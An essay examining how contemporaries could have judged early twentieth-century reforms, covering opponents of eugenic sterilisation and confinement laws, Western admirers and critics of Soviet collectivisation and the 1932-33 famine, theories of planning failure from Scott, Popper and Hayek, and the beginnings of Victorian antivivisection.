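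In Britain the main fight was over confinement. The Mental Deficiency Bill of 1912 would have let magistrates send "defectives" to institutions, possibly for life. It covered defectives if depriving them of "the opportunity of procreating children" seemed desirable in the community's interest. Josiah Wedgwood, a Liberal MP, called this "about the most abominable thing ever suggested". In a parliamentary speech recorded in Hansard, he complained that the bill protected ratepayers but not the people it would lock up, that magistrates could hear cases in private, and that the public had no way to argue with a specialist's diagnosis.

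Only nineteen MPs voted against the bill at its second reading, but the government ran into trouble in committee and withdrew it. When the Home Secretary, Reginald McKenna, introduced a new version in 1913, he credited Wedgwood and another Liberal, Handel Booth, with showing him where the old one infringed individual rights. Hansard (1913) records him saying he had removed anything that might express "the Eugenic idea". The new bill still let officials detain a feeble-minded woman for having an illegitimate child while on poor relief. It became law that year, and McKenna expected it to apply to 20,000 to 30,000 people at first, about a third of the eventual number.

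Wedgwood admitted that many feeble-minded people needed help, and wanted the state to pay for homes they were free to leave. Community Living's *The lone libertarian* notes that he had no apparent experience of mental deficiency and argued purely from individual liberty. He was right about the bill, and most people now share his reason. But he used the same reason to object to compulsion in the National Insurance Act of 1911, which he thought should have helped people to save voluntarily, and few people now consider compulsory insurance unjust.

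### The courts

American judges struck down at least seven of the first nine sterilisation laws challenged in state courts, according to the Michigan Bar Journal's *Haynes v Lapeer Circuit Judge* (2009). New Jersey's was the first. In 1912 a board ordered the sterilisation of Alice Smith, who had epilepsy and had lived in a state institution for ten years. In the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Smith v. Board of Examiners of Feeble-Minded* (1913), Justice Charles Garrison set the order aside because the law singled out people in institutions. He also warned that if a state could sterilise people who had broken no law, on the ground that society would be better without their children, it was hard to see any legal limit to that power. He thought some legislatures might next use it on racial grounds.

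In *Osborn v. Thomson* (1918), a New York Supreme Court judge found a sterilisation law unconstitutional because it allowed surgery on Frank Osborn, a 22-year-old asylum inmate, but made the same surgery a crime if done to a similar young man living with his parents. The judge also concluded that the examiners on the board that wanted to sterilise Osborn "apparently know very little about the subject". One member had never performed the operation, and another had never seen it. The asylum's superintendent knew of no patient among 1,300 on whom it would be desirable to operate. Even Charles Davenport, the leading American eugenicist, testified that he would rather keep the sexes apart than sterilise.

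Indiana's judges objected on procedural grounds. In the 1921 ruling reprinted in Teaching American History's *Judgment on Eugenics Law*, they held that the state had denied an inmate due process because he could not cross-examine the experts, call his own, or dispute the science.

These rulings did protect people, but legislators could get around most of them by redrafting. If a law was unfair because it covered only inmates, a legislature could fix that by extending it to everyone else. Michigan did so in 1923, after its supreme court had struck down a law limited to state institutions, and in 1925 the court upheld the new law by five votes to three. Harry Laughlin of the Eugenics Record Office had already collected the vetoes, including Pennypacker's message, and the adverse judgments in a 1922 book, so that legislatures could write laws that would survive them.

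Justice Howard Wiest, who dissented in Michigan, made an objection that could not be met by redrafting the sterilization law. He wrote that people had a right "to pass through life without mutilation" of their reproductive organs, and that this right was older than any constitution. The law professor who had drafted the statute replied that no modern theory of rights supported this. The professor's suspicion of judges who found rights outside the text was reasonable at the time. The US Supreme Court had invoked due process in 1857 to protect slaveholders' property, and liberty in 1905 to strike down a limit on bakers' working hours. Holmes, who later wrote the opinion against Carrie Buck, dissented in the bakers' case, and most lawyers now think he was right. An observer who always sided with judges defending liberty would therefore have made serious mistakes. But the right Wiest defended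 was much narrower than liberty in general, and it is hard to think of a wrong that it would have prevented anyone from correcting.

### The Catholic Church

Catholics had opposed sterilisation laws for years before the pope condemned them in an encyclical, a letter setting out church teaching. In *Casti Connubii*, Pius XI (1930) accepted that couples could take advice about the health of their future children. He denied that the state could forbid marriage to people it expected to have defective children, or sterilise them against their will. He wrote that the family is "more sacred than the State", and that magistrates have "no direct power over the bodies of their subjects" where there has been no crime.

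That conclusion is close to what most people now believe, but his reasons were different. People today mostly object that the victims did not consent. Pius held that individuals had no right to destroy their own natural functions either, except for the good of the whole body, so he would also have forbidden a woman to choose sterilisation for herself. In the same encyclical he calls contraception "intrinsically vicious" and attacks the idea that husbands and wives have equal rights. His argument also covered only people who had committed no crime, while many American laws applied to convicted criminals.

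A supporter of women's rights in 1930 thus had good reason to distrust Pius as a guide to family law. Religious opinion in general was no guide, because several religious organisations in the United States supported eugenics. But sterilisation bills often failed where enough Catholics organised against them. Adam Cohen, who wrote a history of *Buck v. Bell*, describes the Church and its members as the main obstacle to these laws. Even so, 28 of the 48 states had sterilisation laws by 1931. In New Jersey, the League of Women Voters, founded by suffragists, was among the groups that campaigned to replace the law Alice Smith had overturned.

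### Disputes about heredity

The scientific objections took longer to develop. Lester Ward, an American sociologist, argued in the 1900s and 1910s that ability was spread through all classes but mostly wasted for lack of opportunity. The anthropologist Franz Boas, who had found that the head shapes of immigrants' children differed from their parents', wrote in 1916 that eugenicists should have to prove that a trait was hereditary before acting on it. *Boasian Critiques of Race in The Nation* collects magazine articles from the 1920s in which Boas and his students, including Herskovits, made a similar case to general readers against popular theories of race.

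Biologists had more authority on the subject, and several had changed their minds. Science for the People's *A History of Eugenics in the Class Struggle* lists H. S. Jennings among the prominent biologists who supported the movement before 1915. By 1925 he was explaining that the effects of genes can depend on surroundings, citing an inherited deformity in fruit flies that appears in damp conditions but not in dry ones. In the early 1930s the British zoologist Lancelot Hogben went further, arguing that nobody could say how much of a difference between people was due to heredity without also saying how much their environments varied.

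The best-known attack came from Raymond Pearl, a biologist at Johns Hopkins University who had long supported eugenics. In November 1927, six months after the Supreme Court ruled against Carrie Buck, he published *The Biology of Superiority* (Pearl, 1927) for general readers in the *American Mercury*. In a passage quoted in the Anti-Eugenics Project's *Trait Analysis*, he called eugenic literature "a mangled mess of ill-grounded and uncritical sociology, economics, anthropology, and politics". He added that orthodox eugenicists contradicted genetics when they preached that superior people will have superior children. The biographical page *Raymond Pearl 1879-1940* reports that he lost a job offer from Harvard because of the article.

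These arguments have held up well and are much of the reason people now call eugenic science bad. But they concerned what eugenicists could prove, so the critics could accept eugenics where the proof seemed good enough. Boas thought it proper to prevent births in families whose defects had been rigorously shown to be hereditary. Pearl still favoured eugenics and wanted it done properly, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Erik Visits an American Grave, Part 1,471* (2023), which also describes him as antisemitic. Jennings had welcomed even the small reduction in feeble-mindedness that Punnett's arithmetic allowed.

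Opponents of eugenics also got facts wrong. Booth told the Commons that he had known a woman who became an "idiot" when neighbours brought the bodies of her husband and two sons home from a mine. He thought such cases were becoming rarer because educated people broke bad news more gently. He was right that MPs knew too little about heredity, but his story was not evidence for that claim.

A demand for proof can also delay a good reform. Wedgwood called the Mental Deficiency Bill "a leap in the dark". Lord Derby, then prime minister, had used the same phrase in 1867 about his own act giving more men the vote, and nobody could have proved beforehand how those men would use it. The demand is more reasonable when the step is irreversible and the person affected has refused it, as with surgery on an unwilling inmate.

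### Class and power

The English journalist G. K. Chesterton wrote most of the notes for *Eugenics and Other Evils* (1922) before the First World War, when eugenics was fashionable. In the book, he argued that employers who had kept workers poor now wanted to control their breeding as well. He warned that even if eugenicists meant no harm, a law, once passed, "will obey its own nature, not yours", and that officials could apply a vague word like "feeble-minded" to almost any poor person who annoyed them.

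The text of the Mental Deficiency Bill gave him some support. Wedgwood pointed out that families with money could arrange a guardian for a defective relative, while the poor went to institutions. He asked Leslie Scott, a Conservative who supported the bill, whether he would let officials lock up his own daughter. Scott answered that the bill applied to rich and poor alike, and that working people wanted it. A Manchester trades council representing 33,000 men had petitioned for it, and a speaker for a working women's guild had complained that the country was filling up "with the wrong class".

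Scott had a point, because Wedgwood and Chesterton could not assume that they spoke for the working class. But the trade unionists were not the people officials would detain. Scott's examples include several young women who refused to enter a home or discharged themselves from the workhouse, and he cited their refusals as evidence that the state needed power to hold them. Wedgwood read out a letter from a former inmate of an institution, who asked for the right to an open trial, "such as is not denied to the worst criminal".

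Chesterton's suspicion would also have condemned some reforms that were right, such as the animal welfare act of 1822. The act mostly affected the carters and drovers who worked with horses and cattle, and did nothing about the gentry's foxhunting, but it was still right to stop people from beating horses. In *Eugenics and Other Evils*, Chesterton also objected that politicians found it natural to enforce vaccination but would have thought it mad to enforce baptism. The historian Joe Cain notes in introducing one of the book's essays that critics accused Chesterton of antisemitism, so his sympathy for people without power had limits.

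In a paper for the 1932 International Congress of Eugenics in New York, the American geneticist Hermann Muller argued that there was "no scientific basis" for thinking poorer groups genetically inferior in intellect. He cited studies of foster children and of identical twins raised apart, which suggested that ordinary differences between middle-class homes changed a child's IQ by about 6 points. The circumstances of a professional's child and a labourer's child, or of white and Black children in the South, differed several times as much. Muller therefore expected environment alone to produce gaps of at least 15 or 20 points between such groups, which was what testers had found.

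He was extrapolating beyond the homes in those studies, so he had not shown that heredity contributed nothing. He did not need to show that, because a gap that environment could explain was not evidence of inferior genes. The New York Times' *Holds Capitalism Bars Eugenic Goal* (1932) reported his argument the next day, so newspaper readers could have learned of it.

Muller nevertheless remained a eugenicist. He wanted a revolution first, after which equal opportunity would reveal "the best human material" and society could control who had more children. In *The Swastika Sterilizes*, an article in the Communist magazine *New Masses*, Amberson (1934) cited Muller on the impossibility of "truly eugenic practice under capitalism", which left open whether it might be possible under another system. In 1936, while working in the Soviet Union, Muller wrote to Stalin proposing a programme of artificial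 insemination with sperm from outstanding men.

### What stopped the laws

Opposition had lasting effects in some places. New Jersey never replaced its law, and Pennsylvania's governor vetoed another bill in 1921. Surgeons in Pennsylvania sterilised people anyway. The University of Vermont's *Pennsylvania* counts 270 sterilisations in the state, though no law permitted them. In Indiana, the legislature passed a new law only six years after the court's ruling.

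Britain never legalised sterilisation on eugenic grounds, but it did pass the Mental Deficiency Act. Cain, in *Mental Deficiency Act 1913 (UK) and Karl Pearson's Absence*, finds that campaigning by the Eugenics Education Society played a large part in the effort to get such a law. Wedgwood, a stubborn backbencher, weakened the Act. Prospect's *Eugenics and liberty* (1998) gives him too much credit when it says he kept Britain from passing any eugenics legislation at all.

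Parliament's decision on sterilisation came later and for other reasons. In 1931 the Commons rejected a bill to legalise voluntary sterilisation. A government committee under Laurence Brock recommended legalising it in 1934, but ministers never brought in a bill. Objections to compulsion had less force against a voluntary scheme, but Catholics opposed it because they thought sterilisation wrong even for those who wanted it. Many in the Labour movement suspected that doctors would use it mainly on the poor, and psychiatrists disagreed about how much good it would do.

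The Catholic argument against sterilization, which most people now reject, helped to keep Britain from passing a voluntary sterilization law, and most people now welcome that outcome. Britain may have avoided what happened in Sweden, where a law based on consent led to thousands of operations on people who had little real choice. Critics who feared that a voluntary British scheme would put pressure on poor patients had a better argument than the Catholic one, and they could have made it without knowing what would happen in Sweden.

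### Choosing among the dissenters

By the early 1930s the critics of eugenic laws included a pope, a Marxist geneticist and a Liberal MP, who would have agreed on little else. Agreement from such different starting points is not a reliable sign that they were right, because compulsory smallpox vaccination had attracted the same mixture of opponents in Victorian Britain. Some saw it as an attack on liberty, some objected on religious grounds, and some objected because magistrates punished poor parents who could not afford repeated fines. Others disputed the medical evidence.

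Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, opposed both smallpox vaccination and eugenics. In 1898 he argued from official statistics that vaccination was useless and dangerous. In 1912 he dismissed eugenics as the meddling of "an arrogant scientific priestcraft". Anyone who trusted him because he was a brave and eminent dissenter would have been right about eugenics but wrong about vaccination.

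A reader could judge these objections better by asking which would still hold if the experts were right about the facts. Wallace's case against vaccination depended mostly on the claim that it didn't work, and so did much of Pearl's case against eugenics. Pennypacker and Wiest also objected to surgery on people who had done nothing wrong and had not agreed to it. That objection held in 1905 regardless of what biologists later discovered about heredity. It had little force against vaccination, which involved a scratch on the arm and left a person able to do everything he could do before.

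## Soviet social engineering and state planning

Eugenic laws gave officials power over people in institutions and some of the poor. After 1917 the Soviet government claimed power over nearly everyone and used it to change how people married, farmed, worked and thought. Many educated people in the West admired the attempt, partly because, like eugenics, it promised to apply science to society, and partly because their own economies were failing.

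### From family law to collective farms

The new family law is the reform that looks best today. A 1918 code recognised only civil marriage, let either spouse get a divorce, and gave children born outside marriage the same rights as others. In 1920 the government legalised abortion. Many people in the West now approve of most of these changes, but Soviet citizens had no way to protect them. In 1936, worried about the birth rate, the government published a draft ban on abortion for discussion. Newspapers printed letters from women who objected, but the ban became law about a month later, along with rules that made divorce harder and more expensive.

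The Bolsheviks knew little about the peasants they governed. In *Seeing Like a State*, a study of failed state plans, James C. Scott counts 494 peasants in the party at the time of the revolution. During the civil war the government seized peasants' grain, and they responded by sowing less. In March 1921 Lenin let them sell their surplus again, but a famine that began later that year still killed about five million people. Stalin later ended the free sale of grain because he wanted the grain for export and to feed a growing industrial workforce. From late 1929 the state forced peasants to hand over their land and animals to collective farms, and sent 25,000 party members from the cities to enforce this. In 1930 and 1931 police deported about 1.8 million people as "kulaks". The word meant rich peasants, but officials also applied it to poorer ones who resisted.

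Many peasants left the collective farms when the government briefly eased the pressure to join. In March 1930, after widespread riots, Stalin published an article in which he blamed local officials for using force and said membership had to be voluntary. More than half of rural households belonged to collective farms when it appeared, and by the summer fewer than a quarter did. The government then renewed the pressure, and by the summer of 1932 the share was above 60 percent, according to *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33* (Markevich, Naumenko and Qian, 2024). Many peasants had slaughtered their animals rather than give them up, and Scott estimates that the country lost more than half its livestock.

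Soviet industry did grow quickly. C. L. R. James, a Trinidadian Marxist who detested Stalin, reported that coal output rose from 35.5 million tons in 1928 to 108.9 million in 1935, and that iron output nearly tripled.

The government also took sides in biology. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist from Ukraine, promised bigger harvests from seed that farmers had soaked and chilled before sowing. He relied heavily on questionnaires sent to collective farms, whose managers had good reason to report success, and he claimed that plants could pass on traits acquired during their lives. Hermann Muller, the American geneticist who had written to Stalin about eugenics, argued against him in Moscow in December 1936 and left the country the next year. Nikolai Vavilov, a Soviet geneticist who had built one of the world's great seed collections, stayed in the Soviet Union. Police arrested him in 1940, and he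 died in prison in 1943. In 1948 Lysenko announced that the party's Central Committee had approved his views, and Soviet institutes largely stopped teaching genetics until the mid-1960s. American eugenicists also ignored genetic findings that contradicted their views, but Raymond Pearl lost only a job offer for saying so.

### How many people died

Markevich and colleagues estimate that the famine of 1932–33 killed about seven million people, some 40 percent of them in Ukraine. Demographers quoted in Kyiv Post's *Demographers say almost 4 million Ukrainians killed Holodomor 1932 1933* estimate 8.7 million deaths across the Soviet Union from 1932 to 1934, including 3.9 million in Ukraine. They estimate that Ukraine lost 13 percent of its population and Kazakhstan 22 percent. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine suffered the most deaths in the Holodomor* reports that these demographers reject figures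 of seven million or more for Ukraine alone. *The Soviet Great Famine, 1932–33* lists other estimates of the Soviet total, ranging from 5 million to 10.8 million.

In Kazakhstan the government forced nomadic herders to settle, partly to break up clans it said oppressed them. The Dmitriev Affair's *Famine, 1931-1933* estimates that 1.1 to 1.4 million people died there of hunger or disease.

Historians disagree about why so many Ukrainians died. R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft emphasise the poor harvest and see no bias against Ukrainians as such, and nobody has found an order from Stalin to starve Ukraine. Markevich and colleagues tested the roles of harvest and ethnicity by comparing provinces of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus. Among provinces that produced the same amount of grain in 1932, those with more ethnic Ukrainians had more deaths in 1933, and the state had taken more of their grain.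 Once the researchers allowed for ethnicity, the size of the harvest did not predict deaths. They calculate that deaths in Ukraine would have been 92 percent lower if Ukrainians had died at the same rate as everyone else.

No records give the ethnicity of the dead, so the researchers inferred it from where people lived. Their finding that Ukraine grew enough food in 1932 to feed itself does not depend on that inference. People starved mainly because officials took the grain, which they could have stopped doing.

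The killing continued after the famine. The secret police recorded about 680,000 executions in 1937 and 1938, and the labour camps recorded more than 1.5 million deaths between 1930 and Stalin's death in 1953.

### What the admirers admired

The playwright George Bernard Shaw visited the Soviet Union in July 1931 and met Stalin. He came home predicting "a roaring success", according to United Press Association's *Russia is All Right!* Another report from that week, *Russia Is All Right*, says he called Stalin far abler than the people running capitalism. A Dutch account, *Bezoek Shaw aan Moskou*, says he described his journey home as leaving the land of hope for Western lands of despair.

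He had some reason to say so, since by 1933 about a quarter of American workers had no job. Soviet factories, meanwhile, were short of labour. *Red Medicine*, a survey by two Western health experts, says that people in every city they visited assured them unemployment had been "liquidated".

Sidney and Beatrice Webb were harder to dismiss than Shaw, who enjoyed provoking people. They had spent half a century doing careful social research, and Sidney had twice been a cabinet minister. Webb and Webb (1936), in *Is Soviet Communism a New Civilisation?*, admired production for use instead of profit, planning that had abolished slumps, a duty to work that applied to the rich as well, and equality between the sexes and races. These were decent things to want, and some of them were real. But the Webbs also wrote that every national minority enjoyed "cultural autonomy", a policy the government had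 in practice abandoned in Ukraine in the autumn of 1932.

In the preface to *Soviet Communism*, Webb and Webb (1936) thank the Soviet authorities for answering innumerable questions and helping them go wherever they wanted. Most visitors depended on Intourist, the state travel agency, for hotels, guides and interpreters. A hungry peasant who wanted to complain to a foreigner usually had to do so through a government employee, so he had good reason to keep quiet, like the enslaved people Douglass described.

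The Webbs asked whether there had been a famine. They accepted that many households had run out of food, that some villages had left most of their fields unsown, and that the government had apparently removed hundreds of thousands of families to distant work sites. But they thought the main cause was a "general strike" of peasants against collectivization rather than drought or pests, so they concluded that this was "not what is usually called a famine". That argument concerns the cause of the hunger and gives no reason to think fewer people died. The Webbs also doubted the high estimates of deaths, but largely on the word of officials and of journalists who had kept their permission to work in Moscow.

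The Webbs also described the resisting peasants as "dupes and victims" of the kulaks. They treated refusal as evidence that something was wrong with the people refusing, as Cartwright had in his diagnosis of runaway slaves. Yet they reported in their own book that many peasants expected the state to take whatever they grew, which was a sensible reason to refuse.

The book impressed reviewers. The Spectator's review, *The Empirical Society* (1935), praised it for showing the Soviet Union as a rational society rather than "a ruthless dictatorship". In *The Thirties*, the English journalist Malcolm Muggeridge later mocked readers who wondered how people "so learned and so righteous" could be wrong.

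### What readers could have known

Some of the earliest warnings came from the left and did not depend on predictions about harvests. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, then a socialist, travelled to Russia with a British Labour delegation in 1920 and talked with Lenin. That year, in *The Practice and Theory of Bolshevism*, he argued that the Bolsheviks' methods caused too much suffering and would not produce the society they promised, because people who took power by force would want to keep it. Emma Goldman, an anarchist whom the United States had deported to Russia, asked Lenin to allow free speech, without success. She left in 1921, after the Red Army crushed a sailors' revolt at Kronstadt, and published *My Disillusionment in Russia* in 1923.

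The peasants' resistance was no surprise either. Before mass collectivization, Chamberlin, an American correspondent in Moscow, wrote in *Soviet Russia* that it was a fallacy to think peasants were naturally inclined to communism; they had been revolutionaries while there were big estates to seize.

In the last week of March 1933, newspapers published opposing accounts of conditions in the Soviet countryside. *The Soviet and the Peasantry* (Muggeridge, 1933), published anonymously in the Manchester Guardian, reported that peasants in Ukraine and the North Caucasus had no bread and that the army had in effect occupied the North Caucasus. The next day Gareth Jones, a young Welshman who knew Russian and had walked through villages near Kharkiv, also described hunger to reporters in Berlin. *Famine Grips Russia Millions Dying, Idle on Rise, Says Briton* (New York Evening Post, 1933) quotes him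 on a village where people were eating cattle fodder and only six oxen remained of an earlier 200. He also said that the government had forbidden foreign correspondents to go and see for themselves.

Walter Duranty, who had won a Pulitzer Prize for his reporting from Moscow, replied two days later in the New York Times with *Russians Hungry, But Not Starving* (Duranty, 1933). He objected that a forty-mile walk was a poor sample of such a big country. That was a fair point about evidence, but he also said he believed what Jones had told him about the villages. He denied that anyone was starving to death but conceded "widespread mortality from diseases due to malnutrition". He therefore admitted a great many deaths and disputed only what to call them. He added that you can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. That September he told British diplomats that perhaps ten million people had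 died from lack of food.

Other correspondents also contradicted Jones. *Soviet Rebuttal* quotes one of them, Eugene Lyons, who later admitted that their roundabout phrases had "damned Jones as a liar". According to History Matters' *Mr. Jones*, the correspondents did not dare lose official favour just before the trial of six British engineers, which every editor wanted covered. They all needed the same official's permission to work, so their accounts were not independent.

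The critics made mistakes too. Jones expected the country to collapse, while Duranty said the government would survive, and Duranty was right.

*Agriculture in Russia* (1933), a letter to the editor of The Manchester Guardian, defended the Soviet government by pointing out that Soviet newspapers had been full of reports of mismanagement on the farms for six months. This was true, but the papers were free only to blame managers, village officials and saboteurs, not to argue that peasants should be allowed to leave.

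Seeing the famine did not always change people's minds. Spartacus Educational's *1932-33 Soviet Famine* says that the writer Arthur Koestler, who spent that winter in Kharkiv, saw peasants with swollen hands and feet begging at railway stations. Koestler, a Communist, stayed in the party until 1938. The French novelist André Gide visited the Soviet Union in 1936 as an admirer and honoured guest, but he came back doubting that thought was less free in any other country, even Hitler's Germany.

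### Hollander's explanation

In *Political Pilgrims* (1981), the sociologist Paul Hollander, who had fled Hungary after the revolt of 1956, compared Western intellectuals who visited the Soviet Union, China and Cuba. He thought estrangement from their own societies made them want to find a better one, and that their hosts' "techniques of hospitality", such as flattery and carefully chosen sights, helped convince them that they had found one. He noted that admiration for the Soviet Union peaked in the 1930s, when the government was killing the most people, which suggests that the visitors' need to believe shaped their views more than actual conditions did.

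Critics object that Hollander treats political opinions as symptoms of estrangement. Mass unemployment and the rise of Hitler were reasons to look for an alternative, whatever a visitor's state of mind. Hollander also relied mostly on what enthusiasts published, so it is hard to say how many equally estranged visitors came home unimpressed. The historian Michael David-Fox, who worked in the archives of the Soviet agency that looked after foreign guests, describes visitors with private doubts and purposes of their own in *Showcasing the Great Experiment* (2012).

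Estrangement from their own society does not explain the Webbs' support for the Soviet Union well, since they had been advising governments for decades. David Caute's earlier explanation in *The Fellow-Travellers* (1973), that such people had kept the Enlightenment's faith in reason and planning, fits them better. Estrangement would also be a poor sign that a reformer was wrong. William Lloyd Garrison was right about slavery, and he was so estranged from the United States that he burned a copy of its constitution in public.

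### Scott's four conditions

Scott, a political scientist, wanted to know why plans to improve people's lives have sometimes killed so many of them. He argues that the worst disasters occur only when four conditions are present together.

The first is administrative simplification. Officials cannot tax or manage what they cannot count, so states have given people permanent surnames, mapped their land and standardised their measures. Scott compares this to the modern beehive, which lets a keeper inspect the colony and take its honey without destroying it. A tax collector could hardly make sense of a Russian village, where households held scattered land under local customs. A collective farm, with one manager and one quota, was much easier to understand. Scott thinks simplification is harmless by itself, and welfare states depend on it.

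The second is *high modernism*, his name for strong confidence that society can be redesigned from above using scientific principles. He calls it a faith that borrows the prestige of science without its scepticism. In December 1928, three Americans spent two weeks in a Chicago hotel room planning an enormous Soviet wheat farm, down to the work schedule. The actual farm, near Rostov-on-Don, covered 375,000 acres. It produced a lot of wheat at first but failed economically because its soil, weather, machines and workers differed from those assumed in the plan.

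The third is an authoritarian state willing to use force to carry out the design, and the fourth is a society too weak to resist, usually after war, revolution or economic collapse. Russia had been through all of these by 1921.

Scott attributes the failure to the loss of *metis*, a Greek word he uses for practical knowledge that comes only from experience. Workers can bring a factory almost to a halt by following every rule exactly, because production depends on tricks and judgments that nobody has written down. The planners of collective farms ignored what peasants knew about their own fields, and yields of many crops stagnated for half a century.

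That explains the bad farming better than it explains the deaths. Scott himself says collective farms worked quite well as a way for the state to choose the crops and take the grain. If Ukraine grew enough food in 1932, as Markevich and colleagues find, then the government could have prevented the famine there by leaving the peasants enough to eat, even without better knowledge of farming.

### Popper and Hayek

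The philosopher Karl Popper, an earlier critic of planning, contrasted "utopian" with "piecemeal" social engineering in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). A utopian engineer follows a blueprint for the whole of society, while a piecemeal engineer picks an urgent evil such as unemployment, tries a remedy, compares the result with what he expected, and adjusts the remedy. Popper expected utopian engineering to fail because the planner cannot learn this way. When everything changes at once, nobody can tell which change caused which result. He also thought that the concentrated power a utopian needs would make people afraid to complain, so the planner would not hear about the damage.

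The economist Friedrich Hayek thought the difficulty would exist even if the planner were kind and everyone spoke freely. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) he argued that an economy runs on millions of facts about particular times and places, such as a half-empty ship or an idle machine, and that no office can collect them before they go out of date. Prices pass on the information that matters. If a tin mine fails, tin becomes more expensive, and users all over the world use less of it without knowing why.

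Scott agrees with Hayek about local knowledge but not about the remedy, since he thinks big markets erase local differences much as states do. Popper's account seems the most useful for judging a proposal in advance, because an observer can find out whether a government punishes complaints far more easily than whether its planners have overlooked something about the soil.

The economic objection was available in 1935, when Hayek published a collection of essays against central planning. The Webbs' book came out the same year and has a section answering the "abstract economists".

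### Testing Scott's account

Sterilisation laws in democracies met Scott's first two conditions, since they used mental-age categories and rested on a faith in heredity, but the national governments were not authoritarian. He could reply that this is why the laws harmed tens of thousands of people and not millions. He could also say that the institution was an authoritarian state for its inmates, who could not leave, vote or choose their own lawyers. That seems right, but it means considering how much power a plan's targets have, as well as the country's constitution.

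If we condemned projects just for being high modernist, we would wrongly condemn some great successes. The World Health Organization's campaign against smallpox, which it intensified in 1967, set out to change nature across the whole planet. In parts of India and Bangladesh, vaccinators broke into houses and vaccinated people by force. The last natural case appeared in Somalia in 1977. But the campaign's staff also learned from experience in the field. In Nigeria in 1966, the American doctor William Foege was short of vaccine, so he asked missionaries to report cases by radio and vaccinated only around each outbreak. It worked, and the campaign widely adopted his method instead of vaccinating everyone.

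Sanitation in London is a similar case. Edwin Chadwick, a reformer with great confidence in experts, believed that bad smells caused disease. In the late 1840s he had the sewers flushed into the Thames, from which many Londoners got their drinking water, and this probably made the cholera epidemic of 1848–49 worse. His enemies drove him from office in 1854, but London kept the idea of planned sewers. Joseph Bazalgette later built sewers that carried the waste downstream and helped end cholera in the city.

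Immediate emancipation needed no blueprint for how freed people should live, although it looks dangerous by Popper's standard because it changed a whole society at once and its supporters never meant it to be undone. Defenders of slavery made the same complaint. Antigua skipped apprenticeship in 1834 and freed everyone immediately, and its sugar industry survived. In Scott's terms, the plantation was closer to a planned order than emancipation was, and abolition let workers use what they knew.

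A more serious charge is that Scott chose only failures, so his cases cannot show how many successful plans had the same features. Even the Soviet government had such successes. Its censuses put literacy among people aged nine to 49 at about 57 percent in 1926 and 87 percent in 1939, after a campaign as centralised and confident as any other. Scott says he is not making a blanket case against planning. He credits nineteenth-century engineers and doctors with saving lives, and says that similar plans could spur reform where planners had to negotiate with citizens. This qualification is fair, but it leaves open how often such plans fail.

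*A review of Seeing Like a State in six tweets* objects that Scott's four conditions are not equal. It likens listing them together to explaining a wildfire by brush, drought, wind and a committed arsonist. Scott's own evidence supports this objection. American investors in the 1920s held much the same beliefs as the planners of the Rostov farm and also built giant, factory-like farms. Family farms outlasted them, and the investors lost money. The same mistake did not cause a famine because nobody could force farmers to join or take their grain. *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) also reads Scott as more opposed to authoritarian power than to science, so he and this critic may disagree mostly about emphasis.

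### Whether objectors could speak and people could leave

An observer in 1930 could not have known how collective farms would perform, but could have known whether critics were allowed to speak and whether the plan could be reversed. These conditions do different work. Reversibility says little about whether a plan is right. It mainly affects how much a mistake costs:

*expected harm = chance that the plan is wrong × harm per year × years until someone stops it*.

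If two plans are equally likely to be wrong and equally harmful each year, one that people can stop after two years does a tenth as much harm as one that lasts twenty. Free criticism shortens the time a harmful plan lasts. It also makes reports of success more believable, because such reports are weak evidence where people can be imprisoned for reporting failure.

The formula leaves out damage that continues after a plan ends. Americans could repeal Prohibition and start drinking again, but repealing a sterilisation law did not undo the operations, and a new Soviet decree could not bring back slaughtered cattle or people who had died.

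Reversibility also depends on whose choices a plan removes. Abolitionists wanted emancipation to be permanent, but each freed person could still work for a former owner if the terms were good enough. Collectivization removed that kind of choice. From early 1933, police stopped peasants from leaving Ukraine and the North Caucasus to look for food. The Webbs, writing in 1935, described hungry Ukrainian men travelling to the nearest big market and coming home with sacks of flour.

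Used this way, reversibility is more a reason for caution than a sign of error. A government that silences its critics can still do something right, as the early family law shows, so an observer should not have assumed that every Soviet measure was a mistake. But collectivization gave a clearer warning than most plans do. In the spring of 1930 the government briefly let peasants leave the collective farms, and within months more than half of the households that had joined had left. Stalin's article and the falling membership figures were both public, so a foreign admirer could have asked, without any theory of planning, why the government then began forcing people back in.

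## Moral claims and factual claims in Victorian antivivisection

Many reform movements mix good and bad ideas. Some Western visitors to the Soviet Union, for example, admired both its early family law, which now looks mostly right, and its collective farms, which were a disaster. It helps to separate a movement's *moral claims*, about what matters or what people ought to do, from its *factual claims*, about how the world works. British antivivisectionists claimed, often in the same pamphlet, that an animal's pain counts and that experiments on animals never help medicine, and only the moral claim has lasted.

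### From cattle to laboratories

Martin's Act of 1822, named after the MP who proposed it, protected only farm animals. In 1835 Parliament extended it to other domestic animals and banned baiting and organised fights, and in 1849 it made torturing any domestic animal an offence. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (RSPCA) prosecuted offenders. Holmes and Friese (2020), in *Making the anaesthetised animal into a boundary object*, point out that these laws were aimed at the working class, because people assumed educated men would treat animals gently.

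That assumption became harder to hold in August 1874, when the French physiologist Eugene Magnan injected alcohol and absinthe into two dogs at a British Medical Association meeting in Norwich. Hamilton's *On the Cruelty to Animals Act, 15 August 1876* recounts that doctors in the audience objected, and the president of Ireland's surgical college cut one dog loose and called the magistrates. The RSPCA prosecuted the English doctors who had arranged the demonstration, but the court acquitted them. Frances Power Cobbe, an Anglo-Irish writer on ethics and women's rights, then collected 600 signatures asking the RSPCA to seek legal limits on vivisection. The RSPCA's president disowned her campaign, so in 1875 she founded what became the Victoria Street Society.

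That year Emanuel Klein, an Austrian-born physiologist working in London, told a Royal Commission that he had "no regard at all" for the animals' pain and used anaesthetics only for his own convenience, for instance to avoid being scratched. The biologist Thomas Huxley, who sat on the Commission to defend science, privately called Klein "an unmitigated cynical brute" and later blamed him for the law that followed.

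The 1876 Cruelty to Animals Act required experimenters to hold a licence and use anaesthetics, and to kill an animal before it woke if it would be in pain. Special certificates could waive the last two rules. The government's original bill had banned experiments on dogs and cats, but a deputation of doctors got it changed. In *The Modern Rack*, her collected papers of 1889, Cobbe describes this as the experience that turned her society against half-measures. From 1878 the society demanded total abolition. When it later agreed to seek restrictions as a first step, she left, and in 1898 she founded the British Union for the Abolition of Vivisection.

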